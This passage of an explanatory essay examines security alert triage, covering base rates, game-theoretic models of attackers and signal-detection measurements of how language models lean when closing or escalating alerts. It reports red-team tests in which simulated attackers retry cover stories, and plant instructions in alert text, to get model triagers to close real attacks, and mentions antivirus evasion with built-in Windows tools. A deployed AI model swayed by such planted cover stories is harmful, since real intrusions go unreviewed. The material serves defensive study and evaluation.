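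The answer depends on how we measure a bad outcome. One common measure is avoidable cost, meaning how much more the reviewer spent than someone who knew the truth about that alert. At the invented firm, escalating a benign alert wastes $100. Closing a malicious one wastes $199,900, since even someone who knew about the attack would have paid $100 to escalate it. If p is the base rate and the reviewer has no other evidence, then on average:

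avoidable cost of escalating = (1 − p) × $100

avoidable cost of closing = p × $199,900

The reviewer picks whichever is smaller. If attacks are very rare, closing wastes almost nothing, and if nearly every alert is an attack, escalating wastes almost nothing. The opponent therefore does most harm by choosing the rate at which the two costs are equal, which is again 0.05%. (If the reviewer can also see whether a task runs from a temporary folder, the least favourable prior rises to about 0.12%, the rate at which a task that runs from anywhere else is exactly at the threshold.)

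So preparing for the worst here means assuming a low probability of attack rather than even odds. Missing an attack is so much more harmful than escalating needlessly that the reviewer's decision is already difficult when attacks are rare, which makes the least favourable prior low. It would be 50% only if the two errors were equally harmful.

Attackers may also be unable to produce the least favourable prior. With 40 attack alerts, the highest attack rate they can reach in the common class is 0.013%, and at that rate closing the alert is the right response. In the rare class, they can easily reach 0.05%.

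Without such a limit on the base rate, a minimax rule that minimises the worst total cost escalates every alert, and one that minimises the worst avoidable cost escalates 99.95% of alerts, chosen at random. The inspection game required escalating only 25% because it assumed that the intruder wanted to avoid being caught and that the firm knew how strongly.

### Decision theory or game theory

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined how much a firm loses if it ignores attackers' responses when deciding how sensitive its intrusion detector should be. A more sensitive detector catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Under decision theory, as they define it, the firm takes the probability of attack as given and picks the cheapest setting. Under game theory, hackers can change their behaviour once the firm has chosen.

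The firm's costs were usually lower with game theory, because decision theory often made the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. But when the two methods recommended similar settings, decision theory did at least as well as a game in which both sides move at once. *Configuration of Detection Software*, the pair's 2004 article on detecting fraud, reports the same pattern.

The methods also need different information. Decision theory requires an estimate of how likely an attack is, which Cavusoglu and Raghunathan consider easier to obtain than the attackers' gains and penalties that game theory requires. For the invented intruder, cutting the cost of being caught from $150,000 to $5,000 raised the escalation rate from 25% to 91%. A firm that guessed the gains and penalties could easily do worse than one that used a decent base rate and ignored strategy.

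In one version of the model, the firm moves first and the user then decides whether to commit fraud. In the solution, the firm investigates every alarm and nothing else, and sets the detector to catch a share of frauds equal to the gain from fraud divided by the penalty. The invented intruder gains $50,000 if undetected and loses $150,000 if caught, so the penalty is the $200,000 difference and the share is $50,000 / $200,000, or 25%. The detector's misses make getting caught a matter of chance, as random escalation does in the inspection game.

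Van Binsbergen and Marx found a mistake in the reasoning behind this solution. The reasoning assumes there is a cheapest policy that makes fraud strictly unprofitable, but the firm can always save a little more by inspecting slightly less. Correcting the mistake makes a negligible practical difference. In the correct equilibrium, the user gains exactly as much from honesty as from fraud, and chooses honesty.

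Their broader objection is more useful for triage. Decision theory doesn't have to treat the probability of attack as fixed. If the firm moves first, an analyst can draw a decision tree in which each possible policy is followed by the attacker's best response, and the tree gives the same answer as the game-theoretic model. The mistake is to evaluate a new policy with a base rate measured under the old one. A firm deciding whether to close a class of alerts should estimate how many attacks the class will contain after intruders have had a year to notice the change.

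Solving a decision tree once isn't enough when both sides choose at the same time and their equilibrium strategies are random, as in the inspection game. A firm that expects many attacks escalates every alert, which deters attackers and makes the expectation wrong. Van Binsbergen and Marx suggest revising the firm's tree and the attacker's in turn until the two agree, but warn that this may never happen. A firm that resets its rule for closing alerts each year, based on the previous year's tickets, follows a similar procedure, and its base rate could rise and fall indefinitely.

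### Games with many kinds of alert

Real teams have many classes of alert and too few analysts, so they must also decide which alerts to investigate. Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017) modeled this decision as a game in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*. They considered systems that hold sensitive records, such as medical ones, which both outside attackers and dishonest employees might want. In a related model, *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), an auditor faces several potential violators. Each weighs the gain from a violation against the chance and consequences of detection, and may be deterred altogether.

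The usual practice of investigating the most serious alerts first is easy to exploit. In *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, Schlenker, Xu and colleagues give the example of a team that inspects only alerts from its most valuable systems. An attacker who learns this can attack less valuable systems and avoid detection indefinitely. The paper's model, developed with experts from the US Air Force, groups alerts by severity and the system they come from. The defender chooses how many alerts from each group to give each analyst, and the attacker then chooses a system and a method of attack.

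Within a group, the model gives every alert the same chance of investigation:

chance that someone investigates an alert = investigations in the group / alerts in the group

The A / (A + N) limit also affects which alert class an attacker would choose. With 5,000 investigations a year and no evidence beyond each alert's class, the invented firm could examine all 400 alerts in the rare class but only 1.5% of those in the common class. An attacker who could trigger an alert in either class would therefore choose the common one, where the large number of benign alerts lowers both the base rate of attacks and the attacker's risk of being investigated.

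Schlenker and colleagues proved that finding the best allocation is computationally hard (NP-hard), partly because analysts can't divide their work arbitrarily. In their example, an analyst needs 0.4 of a shift for each alert of one kind, so they can finish only two per shift. A simpler calculation based on averages gives a figure of 2.5 alerts per shift, which no schedule can achieve.

Tong and colleagues extend the game over many rounds. In each round, benign alerts arrive, the attacker sees them and decides which attacks to launch, and the defender chooses which alerts to investigate from the mix of benign and attack alerts. They assume the attacker knows the defender's policy and everything the defender has already inspected, but not what the defender will inspect next. A budget limits the number of attacks, so it takes the place of A. They concede that this budget is hard to estimate,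 but report that their method tolerates errors in it.

The researchers find a policy by training each side against the other. One learning program computes the attacker's best response to the defender's current mix of policies, and another computes the defender's best response to the attacker's mix. The researchers add both responses to the list of available strategies, solve the game again and repeat. In tests on network intrusion and fraud data, the resulting policies did better than the alternatives against such an attacker. They also did better in nearly all cases when some of the assumptions were false. *SAC-AP* (2022) solves the same kind of game with a different learning algorithm.

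Attackers can also target the analysts' time. In *Two Can Play That Game*, the attacker tries to push a team's backlog above a set level by generating extra alerts. The researchers proved that some defender policy is robust against any such attacker, and the policy their system learned seemed close to it at first. But when they relaxed their assumptions about the attacker, they found a strategy that used a few extra alerts to exhaust the team's reserve of additional inspections, after which the attacker could overwhelm the team. Retraining against that strategy fixed the weakness, and another search found no other harmful strategies.

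All of these models start after the evidence has been used. Schlenker and colleagues assume that no one can tell the alerts in a group apart, whereas a triage model reads each alert and may find a change record or a suspicious folder. Random investigation makes most sense for alerts that still look alike after such checks. If it replaced the checks, analysts would spend time on alerts that a quick lookup could have cleared. The simulated attackers in Tong and colleagues' tests also always look for the best available attack, and real intruders may be much less thorough.

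### Can attackers see the policy?

Most intruders have never seen the rules their target uses to close alerts. If they can't observe a policy, they can't respond to it, and the base rate should stay roughly the same. On this view, the game-theoretic models describe a rare kind of attacker, and a firm that plans for one will escalate too many alerts.

Sophos's data gives the objection some support. The 15 Microsoft programs that attackers abused most were nearly the same as the year before, and in nearly the same order. If attackers were constantly adjusting to defenders' policies, we would expect the list to change more. But the list could equally have stayed stable because defenders kept excusing the same programs, which would have given attackers no reason to change.

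Attackers can predict a defender's policy without seeing it. CISA reports that security vendors may assume built-in tools are safe, and that administrators who worry about their own tools being blocked ask for standard configurations that allow them. It also finds that many organisations use default logging settings, which may not record enough detail to distinguish an intruder from an administrator. Elastic and Splunk publish their detection rules openly. The BlackBasta leader didn't need to know any particular victim's policy to conclude that standard utilities would go unnoticed.

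Attackers can also buy security products and test their methods on them. Barr-Smith and colleagues tested ten popular antivirus products by using six built-in Windows tools to open a connection that would let an outsider run commands. The products detected four of the 60 attempts. Nine months after the researchers told the vendors, the products detected 25 of the 60. The researchers then changed the hidden code but not the tools' command lines, and evaded detection in 19 of those 25 cases. An attacker could similarly test innocent-sounding explanations on a commercial language model, especially if many firms use the same model with similar instructions.

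Another, more theoretical reply is that a firm can plan for an attacker who knows everything without risking a worse outcome than it planned for. Schlenker and colleagues' game is zero-sum, meaning the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. In such a game, the defender's best policy is the same whether the attacker sees it first or both sides choose at once. Tong and colleagues add that a less informed attacker can only improve the defender's results.

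This guarantee doesn't make the policy the cheapest one against intruders who never adapt. It also fails when one side's loss doesn't equal the other's gain, as in the inspection game, where a missed attack costs the invented firm $200,000 but earns the intruder only $50,000. In that game, the firm benefits when intruders know about the random escalations, because those who don't know won't be deterred.

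Attackers can guess some features of benign activity more easily than others. Anyone can guess that defenders tend to excuse schtasks.exe or a task called "WinUpdate", so a low rate of past attacks with those features is a poor guide to the future. An outsider is much less likely to know which account deploys software at a particular firm, or which servers it patches on Tuesdays, so past rates based on such local details should stay accurate for longer. These rates are least reliable against an intruder who has been inside the network long enough to learn those details. CISA describes one recent case in which intruders kept long-term access to a victim's network and lived off the land throughout.

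## Which way language models lean when they triage alerts

Researchers have tested several language models on alerts already known to be malicious or harmless, and found errors in both directions. Some models dismissed about half of the attacks, while others treated ordinary administration as an intrusion. A model can miss attacks either because it leans towards closing alerts or because it is poor at telling attacks from harmless activity.

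### Separating ability from lean

Signal detection theory separates the two by treating a model as if it gives each alert a suspicion score and escalates every alert above a cutoff. The scores of benign alerts form a bell curve around a low average, and those of malicious alerts form an overlapping curve around a higher average.

The model's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It measures how well the model tells the two kinds of alert apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the averages. The model leans towards closing alerts if c is positive and towards escalating them if c is negative.

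Both can be estimated without seeing any scores, from the share of malicious alerts that the model escalates (the hit rate, H) and the share of benign alerts that it escalates (the false-alarm rate, FA):

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

For example, a model that escalates 84% of malicious alerts and 16% of benign ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If its cutoff moves up by one standard deviation, it escalates only 50% of malicious alerts and about 2% of benign ones. Its miss rate has roughly tripled, but d′ is still 2, while c has risen from 0 to 1.

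Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, argues that a model with poor sensitivity needs better training data or a better design, while a model with a misplaced criterion only needs that criterion adjusted.

### Five models on the same thousand detections

*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for five models that had no special training for triage. The CrowdStrike researchers used 1,000 Windows detections that human analysts had labelled malicious or benign. A record typically includes the command lines of the process and its parents, how common the file is and the sensor's severity rating. One benign alert for "process injection" turned out to be PowerPoint, which Windows had started normally.

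| Model | Accuracy | Benign cases recognised | Malicious cases recognised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | 97.2% | 47.0% | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| Nemotron Nano | 65.8% | 63.7% | 67.2% | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 85.9% | 50.9% | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Nemotron Super | 62.1% | 80.6% | 50.3% | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.8% | 91.3% | 31.4% | 0.87 | 0.92 |

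The last two columns come from applying the formulas to the published rates. The rates also reveal how many of the cases were malicious. If m is the malicious share, then for Opus 4.6:

m × 47.0% + (1 − m) × 97.2% = 66.6%, so m ≈ 61%

The other four models' figures imply nearly the same share.

Opus 4.6 is more than twice as good at telling malicious cases from benign ones as Nemotron Nano, a much smaller Nvidia model, but its accuracy is barely higher. Opus leans so strongly towards closing alerts that it dismisses 53% of the malicious ones, while Nano has almost no lean, which suits this sample much better. Khanna and colleagues conclude that greater general ability doesn't automatically carry over to triage, but the difference in sensitivity suggests otherwise.

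Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super have the same sensitivity, so the seven-point gap between their accuracies comes from the difference in how they lean. Calling every case malicious would have scored 61%, which is higher than Haiku's accuracy.

If Opus kept its sensitivity but had the best cutoff for this sample, it would recognise about 88% of the malicious cases and 75% of the benign ones. Its accuracy would be about 83%, roughly what CrowdStrike achieved by training a model for the task (82.6%). These figures are theoretical, because moving the cutoff would require Opus to produce suspicion scores that rank the alerts as well as d′ implies.

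### What kind of alert stream would suit Opus 4.6

We can calculate how rare attacks would have to be for Opus's lean to be correct. In this model, the likelihood ratio of the evidence exactly at the cutoff is:

exp(d′ × c) = exp(1.84 × 0.99) ≈ 6.2

Opus therefore escalates an alert only when the evidence is at least 6.2 times as likely if the activity is malicious as if it is benign. If a miss is as bad as a needless escalation, this cutoff is right when benign alerts outnumber malicious ones by 6.2 to 1 (about 14% malicious). In CrowdStrike's sample, malicious cases outnumbered benign ones by about three to two.

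Misses usually cost more than needless escalations, which lowers the base rate of malicious alerts at which Opus's lean is appropriate. That rate is about 1.6% if a miss costs ten times as much as a needless escalation, and about 0.008% at the invented firm's costs.

That is close to the 0.01% base rate of the invented firm's common class, so a model with this sensitivity and lean would have almost the right cutoff there. In the rare class, it would miss about five of the ten attacks a year. The expected loss would be about $1.06 million, when sending all 400 alerts to analysts would cost only $40,000. (Opus's rates come from a different kind of alert, so this only illustrates how the same lean can suit one class and not another.)

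Opus may have applied a sensible prior to an unusual sample. The prompts that Khanna and colleagues publish don't specify how many cases are malicious or how much harm a mistake would do, and it is usually correct to assume that a security alert is harmless. But the records can also include the percentage of detections that were confirmed as threats and the general accuracy of the detection mechanism. Both are evidence of the base rate for a narrower class of alerts. Opus may have given them too little weight, but we can't tell from its verdicts alone.

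These derived figures assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli tested the assumption on three small models that answered factual questions, and it failed for all three. The scores for correct answers, which correspond to malicious alerts, varied more than the scores for wrong ones. The narrower curve was roughly 0.52 to 0.84 times as wide as the other.

If malicious alerts varied this much more than benign ones, Opus's lean would suit a stream that was 16–24% malicious, instead of 14%, when both kinds of error matter equally. The best cutoff would be about 73–80% accurate instead of 83%. Opus would still be far more sensitive than Nano. These figures are approximate because a single pair of rates isn't enough to work out how wide the curves are, but Opus clearly leans towards closing alerts in this sample.

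### Attacks lost in a simulated company

Canale found a similar lean in a simulation based on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. In the default version, 200 people and 23 software services generate about 415,000 log events a day, across 35 kinds of log. The simulation adds 26 types of attack, along with benign activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to incidents. The program generates every event, so it has a record of which ones belong to an attack.

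Conventional software first combines weak signals into alerts. The language model then receives each alert with up to 25 of the underlying events and details of the accounts and devices involved. In the two-day run that compared the models, the conventional software detected 39 of 73 attacks. It raised 49 false alerts during the scored period, and for 59 of its alerts, the information given to the model included part of a scored attack.

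| What reviews the alerts | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | none | none |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Flash-lite with a stricter closing rule | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Gemini 4 as an agent with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 (23%) |

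Canale counts a detected attack as lost only if none of its alerts reaches an analyst. This is a better measure of harm than the number of closed alerts, because one attack can trigger several alerts. With the ordinary closing rule, both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but flash-lite lost 44% of the detected attacks and Gemini 4 lost 31%.

Gemini 4 escalated 38 of the 59 attack alerts and five of the 49 false ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.64 and a c of about 0.45. For flash-lite, d′ is about 1.33 and c is about 0.73. Both models leaned towards closing alerts even though more than half of them were real, but neither leaned as far as Opus 4.6 did on CrowdStrike's detections. No answer cited an event missing from the material, so invented evidence doesn't explain the errors.

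These rates are uncertain because they are based on only 39 detected attacks. Gemini 4's true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 46%, so this run is not enough to show that it loses fewer attacks than flash-lite. The simulation also records every layer of the company's systems and, by default, supplies all the information needed to connect them. Canale therefore treats its favourable results as best cases, and models could well do worse on real logs, which have gaps.

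### When attackers retry a cover story

Canale also measured how often the models closed an attack when a simulated attacker supplied a cover story and could try again after a failure. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without a cover story. Of the remaining 27, it closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 without a cover story. Of the rest, it closed 17% after one attempt, and that share was the same after four.

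Including those they closed anyway, flash-lite closed about 74% of the attacks and Gemini 4 about 29%. The stricter closing rule reduced the success rate of cover stories to 30% within eight attempts for flash-lite and 8% within four for Gemini 4. In a separate test, text that tried to give the model instructions had almost no effect, causing flash-lite to close one case and Gemini 4 none.

These closures are more informative about the cause than the earlier miss rates. The closing rule was the same with and without the cover story, and nothing in the test changed how common attacks were. The cover story had a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly have affected the verdict. The extra closures are therefore good evidence that the models gave reassuring text too much weight.

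Random variation between attempts probably doesn't explain most of them. When Canale repeated the triage stage, the verdicts on all 169 alerts didn't change, although Gemini 4 isn't always consistent.

A successful cover story also reduces a model's sensitivity, because it lowers the suspicion score of an attack but doesn't change the scores of benign alerts. Lowering the cutoff can catch some of the missed attacks, but only by escalating more benign alerts.

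### Models that mistake administration for an attack

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found that models leaned the other way. Their benchmark, AuditBench, contains detailed logs of what programs did on Windows and Linux machines. The researchers recorded some of these logs themselves and took the rest from a public dataset produced by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the part that corresponds to triage, a model has to decide whether the logs around an alert show an attack. The benign scenarios include system administration, software installation and false alarms from an automated detector.

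The logs are too long for some models to read at once, so the researchers split them into chunks of 400 lines. They asked each model to rate its suspicion as low, medium or high, and counted only "high" as malicious.

| Model | Attack scenarios flagged | Benign chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 10 | 12 of 166 (7%) |
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 15 of 166 (9%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10 | 24 of 166 (14%) |
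| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 133 of 166 (80%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 134 of 166 (81%) |

The two columns can't be turned into a d′, because they count different things. An attack counts as caught if the model flags any chunk of its scenario, while each benign chunk flagged counts as a separate error. This scoring makes the two Gemini models' perfect results much less impressive. Most attack scenarios contained several chunks, so a model that flagged 81% of chunks at random would catch all ten attacks about four times in five.

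Even GPT-5's low false-alarm rate could create a lot of work. The ten benign scenarios from the DARPA data each contained 3 to 28 chunks. If GPT-5's errors were spread evenly among the chunks, it would raise at least one false alarm in about six of the ten scenarios. The errors may well have fallen in fewer scenarios, but a team that reviewed whole scenarios would still see a higher false-alarm rate than the table shows.

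Anand and colleagues looked across all of the benchmark's tasks at the 19 false alarms that at least four models shared. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on names, and in 17 they cited a sequence of events. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 flagged a scheduled task called "clear_logs", which ran a script with full system privileges. Four of the 19 were hard to judge without knowing more about the organisation, including one in which someone had disabled system integrity checks.

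An administrator might well give a routine clean-up task this name, while an intruder can choose a more reassuring one. A model that trusts names too much could therefore flag the administrator's task and dismiss the intruder's. AuditBench doesn't test deliberate evasion, but its false alarms and the results with Canale's cover stories could both come from models giving too much weight to descriptive text.

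Strong models can triage alerts without leaning far in either direction. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 recognised 52 of 55 attack alerts and all 80 false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 54 attacks and 73 false alerts. GPT-4o-mini recognised 47 attacks and 46 false alerts, which gives it a c of about −0.43. The alerts came from two public collections of network traffic, which may have been in the models' training data. These attacks may also be easier to recognise than an intruder who uses an administrator's tools.

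### Verdicts from a summary and from evidence

Eilertsen and colleagues tested the workflow described in the first section on two half-hour periods of logs from one web server. One period contained a password-guessing attack, and the other was harmless. The alert read only "Suspicious behaviour". Four models judged each period 100 times from a brief summary of the network alerts, and another 100 times after the workflow had gathered evidence from the logs.

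| Input | True nature | Called malicious | Called benign | Called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Attack | 0% | 34% | 66% |
| Summary | Benign | 0% | 44% | 56% |
| Gathered evidence | Attack | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| Gathered evidence | Benign | 0.5% | 57% | 43% |

These are averages across the four models, with most figures rounded to the nearest whole number. The paper says that all the models wrongly called the attack benign when they had only the summary, but its detailed results show that most verdicts were "uncertain". If uncertain alerts went to an analyst, the models would have closed about a third of the attack cases with only the summary and 2% with the evidence.

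Individual results were much more extreme than the averages. Given only the summary, Google's Gemma 3 called every case benign, so it didn't distinguish the two periods at all and leaned completely towards closing. Given the evidence, GPT-5-mini called the attack malicious all 100 times and the harmless period uncertain all 100 times. It separated the two perfectly but would have closed no alerts, so it would have saved analysts no time.

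If a firm fixed this by closing every alert that GPT-5-mini calls uncertain, it could miss attacks whenever the search for evidence failed. GPT-5-mini called every attack case uncertain when it saw only the summary, so the rule would have closed all of them. With the gathered evidence, the rule would have made no mistakes in this test.

The experiment gives little indication of how often a model would recognise other attacks, because a hundred runs on the same half-hour measure consistency rather than accuracy across different cases. The instructions also told the models to look for repeated login failures, and the attack produced 286 of them. An intruder who used a stolen password to create one scheduled task would leave much less evidence.

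### What moves the lean

The choice of model matters. On the same 1,000 records, the criterion ranged from −0.05 for Nemotron Nano to 0.99 for Opus 4.6. In AuditBench, the models mostly made different mistakes on the same logs. Across its four tasks, 350 distinct false alarms were each raised by only one or two models, and 19 by at least four.

The input format can matter just as much. Anand and colleagues supplied some activity both as raw logs and in a compact form that lists which program acted on which file or connection. On the same five benign scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 18 of 21 chunks in the compact form but two of 32 in the raw logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 18 of 21 in the compact form, but seven of 32 in the raw logs. GPT-5 mini missed all three comparable attacks in the compact form and caught all three in the raw logs, with no false alarms in either.

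The amount of input also affects the result. As the compact chunks grew from 200 lines to 1,600, the share of benign chunks that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged rose from 67% to 100%. Longer logs give a model more chances to find something odd, which might explain why models were more suspicious in AuditBench than with CrowdStrike's short records. But the two tests had no models in common, so differences between the models could also explain the gap.

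The studies disagree partly because they define verdicts differently. GPT-5 mini appears to lean towards closing alerts in AuditBench, where it missed three of the five attacks that the researchers had recorded themselves. In the Oslo study, it never called anything benign. AuditBench treats medium suspicion as benign, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues told their models to use "benign" and "malicious" only when highly confident. A doubtful case therefore counts as benign in AuditBench and unresolved in the Oslo study, even if the model's assessment is the same.

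Changing the instructions can shift a model's lean, but not predictably. When Anand and colleagues rewrote their triage prompt, Llama 4 Maverick's F1 score on the compact logs rose from 0.17 to 0.45, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms.) *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies signal detection theory to a different task, refusing unsafe requests. According to its title, instructions affected the models' lean more than their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

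Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is a poor way to adjust the lean. Cacioli found that raising it moved the criterion but also changed the measured sensitivity and made the answers less accurate. Training can also shift the lean. In Canale's experiments, one training method made a small model close more alerts for attacks of unfamiliar types.

Giving a model more information or tools can improve its sensitivity, shift its lean toward escalating or dismissing alerts, or do both. When Canale removed the details about accounts and devices, sensitivity fell: the share of all attacks still flagged after flash-lite's review dropped from 30% to 21%, with no change in false positives. Letting flash-lite investigate with tools raised the share to 47%, but false positives rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day, so much of the gain probably came from a lower threshold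 for escalating.

The evidence doesn't support a general claim that language models are too trusting or too suspicious. Opus 4.6 and both of Canale's Gemini models leaned towards closing alerts, and the five standard approaches that Tsegai and colleagues compared each missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts. But a firm can't assume its own system will do the same, even if it uses one of these models, because a different log format or definition of "benign" could reverse the result.

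The hypothetical firm would have to test the whole system on its own alerts, and it would struggle to collect enough attack alerts. Measuring a hit rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 of them. The firm gets only 40 a year, so it would have to save more than two years' worth or stage some attacks itself.

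## Estimating the prior and building it into the model's verdict

After a firm measures its model's lean, it has to decide what the lean should be, which depends on how common attacks are in each class of alert. The invented firm has only 40 attack alerts a year, across all classes, to estimate this from. It then has to build the estimates into the verdicts by stating them in the prompt, training the model on the firm's own labelled alerts, or adjusting the model's scores afterwards.

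### Choosing the classes

A sensible starting point is to define each class by detection rule, account type and machine role. The alert contains all three before anyone investigates, and an intruder can't change them by writing reassuring text in a description field. They also separate activities with different risks. For example, a deployment account creates tasks all day, while a payroll clerk's account almost never does.

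Narrower classes contain fewer cases. Splitting the invented firm's alerts by ten rules, eight account types and five machine roles would give 400 classes, at least 360 of which would record no attacks in a typical year. Most of the work is therefore deciding how to interpret a count of zero.

### A class with no attacks in 400 alerts

Suppose 400 of the invented firm's 300,000 deployment-account alerts each year come from domain controllers, the servers that check logins for the whole network. None of the 30 attacks in the common class happened on a domain controller, so the recorded base rate for those 400 alerts is zero.

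A prior of zero is never safe, because no evidence can raise it. A reviewer who started from zero would close the alert even if the task ran known ransomware. Real triage records contain such zeros. In the PowerPoint alert printed by Khanna and colleagues, the percentage of detections confirmed as threats is listed as 0.0, and the model's explanation includes this figure as a reason to call the alert benign. The verdict was right, but the 0.0 could be based on ten thousand detections or on three.

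A beta-binomial model deals with this by treating the class as one of a family of similar classes, whose attack rates vary around an average:

estimated rate = (a + attacks) / (a + b + alerts)

Here a / (a + b) is the family's average rate, and a + b is the weight given to that average, measured in alerts. The more alerts a class has of its own, the less the family average affects its estimate. *LLM-Prior* (2025), which uses a language model to turn verbal descriptions into priors of this kind, gives the example of a coin that lands heads in eight of ten tosses. The most probable value for its chance of heads is 0.8 with a flat prior, but 0.67 with a prior centred on 0.5 that has the weight of ten tosses.

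When attacks are rare, the weight of the family average depends on how much the true rates differ between its classes:

a + b ≈ average rate / variance of the rates

The invented firm's deployment-account tasks have an average rate of 0.01%. If the rates for different machine roles have a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, then a + b is about 10,000, so a = 1 and b = 9,999.

The firm could also choose a different family. Suppose other accounts created 50 tasks on domain controllers, two of which were attacks, and the firm gives these 50 alerts full weight.

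| Invented firm: 0 attacks in 400 alerts | a | b | Estimated rate | Decision at the 0.05% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate | – | – | 0 | Close, whatever the evidence |
| Flat prior | 1 | 1 | 0.25% | Escalate |
| Pooled with the same account's other tasks | 1 | 9,999 | 0.0096% | Close |
| Pooled with other accounts' tasks on domain controllers | 2 | 48 | 0.44% | Escalate |

The choice of family changes the estimate by a factor of 46, and 400 harmless alerts are too few to show which family is right. When a class has no attacks in n alerts, the true attack rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, or 0.75% here. The firm would need 6,000 harmless alerts, or 15 years of records, to bring that limit down to the closing threshold.

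A better model lets account type and machine role each have their own effect. Among the invented firm's other accounts, the odds of attack are 2 to 48 on domain controllers and 10 to 390 overall, so a domain controller multiplies the odds by about 1.6. Applying the same factor to the deployment account gives a base rate of about 0.016%, which is still below the threshold. (This factor rests on two attacks, so it could easily be several times too low.)

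Missed attacks make a clean record less informative. If reviewers catch only 60% of attacks, 400 alerts with no recorded attack provide about as much evidence as 240 with perfect records. The firm should use 240 in the formula and correct the family average as well. The usual correction, scaling up the recorded rate, doesn't help here because the rate stays at zero.

### Testing the estimate against attackers' choices

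The estimate of 0.016% describes the past, so the firm should also check what would happen if attackers moved into the class. If all 40 of its attack alerts fell in the class, the base rate would be 40 / 440, or 9.1%. One attack every five years would be enough to raise the base rate to the threshold.

Failing this test isn't enough to justify escalation. The invented firm could divide its common class, which passes as a whole, into 750 groups of 400 alerts, and every group would fail. An intruder who can already go unnoticed anywhere in the common class gains nothing by moving to one part of it, unless that part is worth more.

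Domain controllers are worth more, because whoever controls one can usually take over every account in the network. The firm should therefore escalate these 400 alerts and keep closing the rest of the class. This costs $40,000 a year, which the firm recovers if it stops one attack every five years. Intruders might switch to other servers, but the firm still gains if they can do less damage there.

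### Stating the base rate in the prompt

The simplest way to use an estimate is to include it in the model's instructions, but the model may not give it the right weight. Early results were poor. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open-weight models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and were told that the base rate was either 20% or 80%. Raising the base rate from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds by 16. Before assistant training, the models moved only 6–51% as far as they should have on a logarithmic scale. After it, five of the six moved too far, by factors of 1.3 to 3.9.

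Errors this large would matter a great deal in triage. Suppose a model assumes even odds until the invented firm tells it that 2.5% of rare-class alerts are attacks. It should then give a task that runs from a temporary folder a 34% chance of being malicious. If the model under-reacted or over-reacted as much as Laubrock's did, its answer could be anywhere from 94% to about 0.001%. At the lower figure, the firm would close an alert that has a one-in-three chance of being an attack.

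Models that reason before they answer do much better when the problem is fully specified. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built the ProteinWorld test, in which a model classifies imaginary proteins from the results of imaginary experiments. The names and probabilities are new for each problem, so the model can't have memorised them. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities when a formula existed, stayed consistent over ten or more results, and came close to the correct probabilities on harder problems when they could run code.

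The two studies are compatible, since Laubrock measured immediate answers. But ProteinWorld has known rules for how often each type of protein produces each result. Nobody can give a triage model the equivalent figures for intruders, so it has to estimate them, and a bad estimate can make its verdict wrong even if its arithmetic is correct.

The order of the questions can matter too. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether someone who had recently performed surgery was a doctor or a nurse. When it first had to estimate how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, in all 210 trials it gave a probability of 100%, which leaves no room for later evidence. When it estimated those rates last, its median probability was 95%.

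A prompt can also imply a base rate without giving a number. Every triage call in Canale's experiments included the sentence "Legitimate activity that looks suspicious is common". That is true of most real alert queues, but 57% of the scored alerts in the run that compared models were genuine. The sentence may have contributed to the models' tendency to close alerts.

### Correcting the score outside the model

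A firm can apply the base rate itself after the model has produced its output, rather than rely on the model to do so. The firm then needs a model that outputs a probability, and needs to know the base rate already built into that probability. For a trained model, that base rate is usually the share of malicious cases in its training data.

Saerens and colleagues published the standard correction in 2002. It applies when the share of malicious cases has changed but each kind of case still looks the same, a situation known as prior shift:

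corrected odds = model's odds × (prior odds in the new stream / prior odds in the training data)

Suppose that half the training data was malicious, and that the model gives an alert a 30% chance of being malicious in a stream where only 1% of alerts are:

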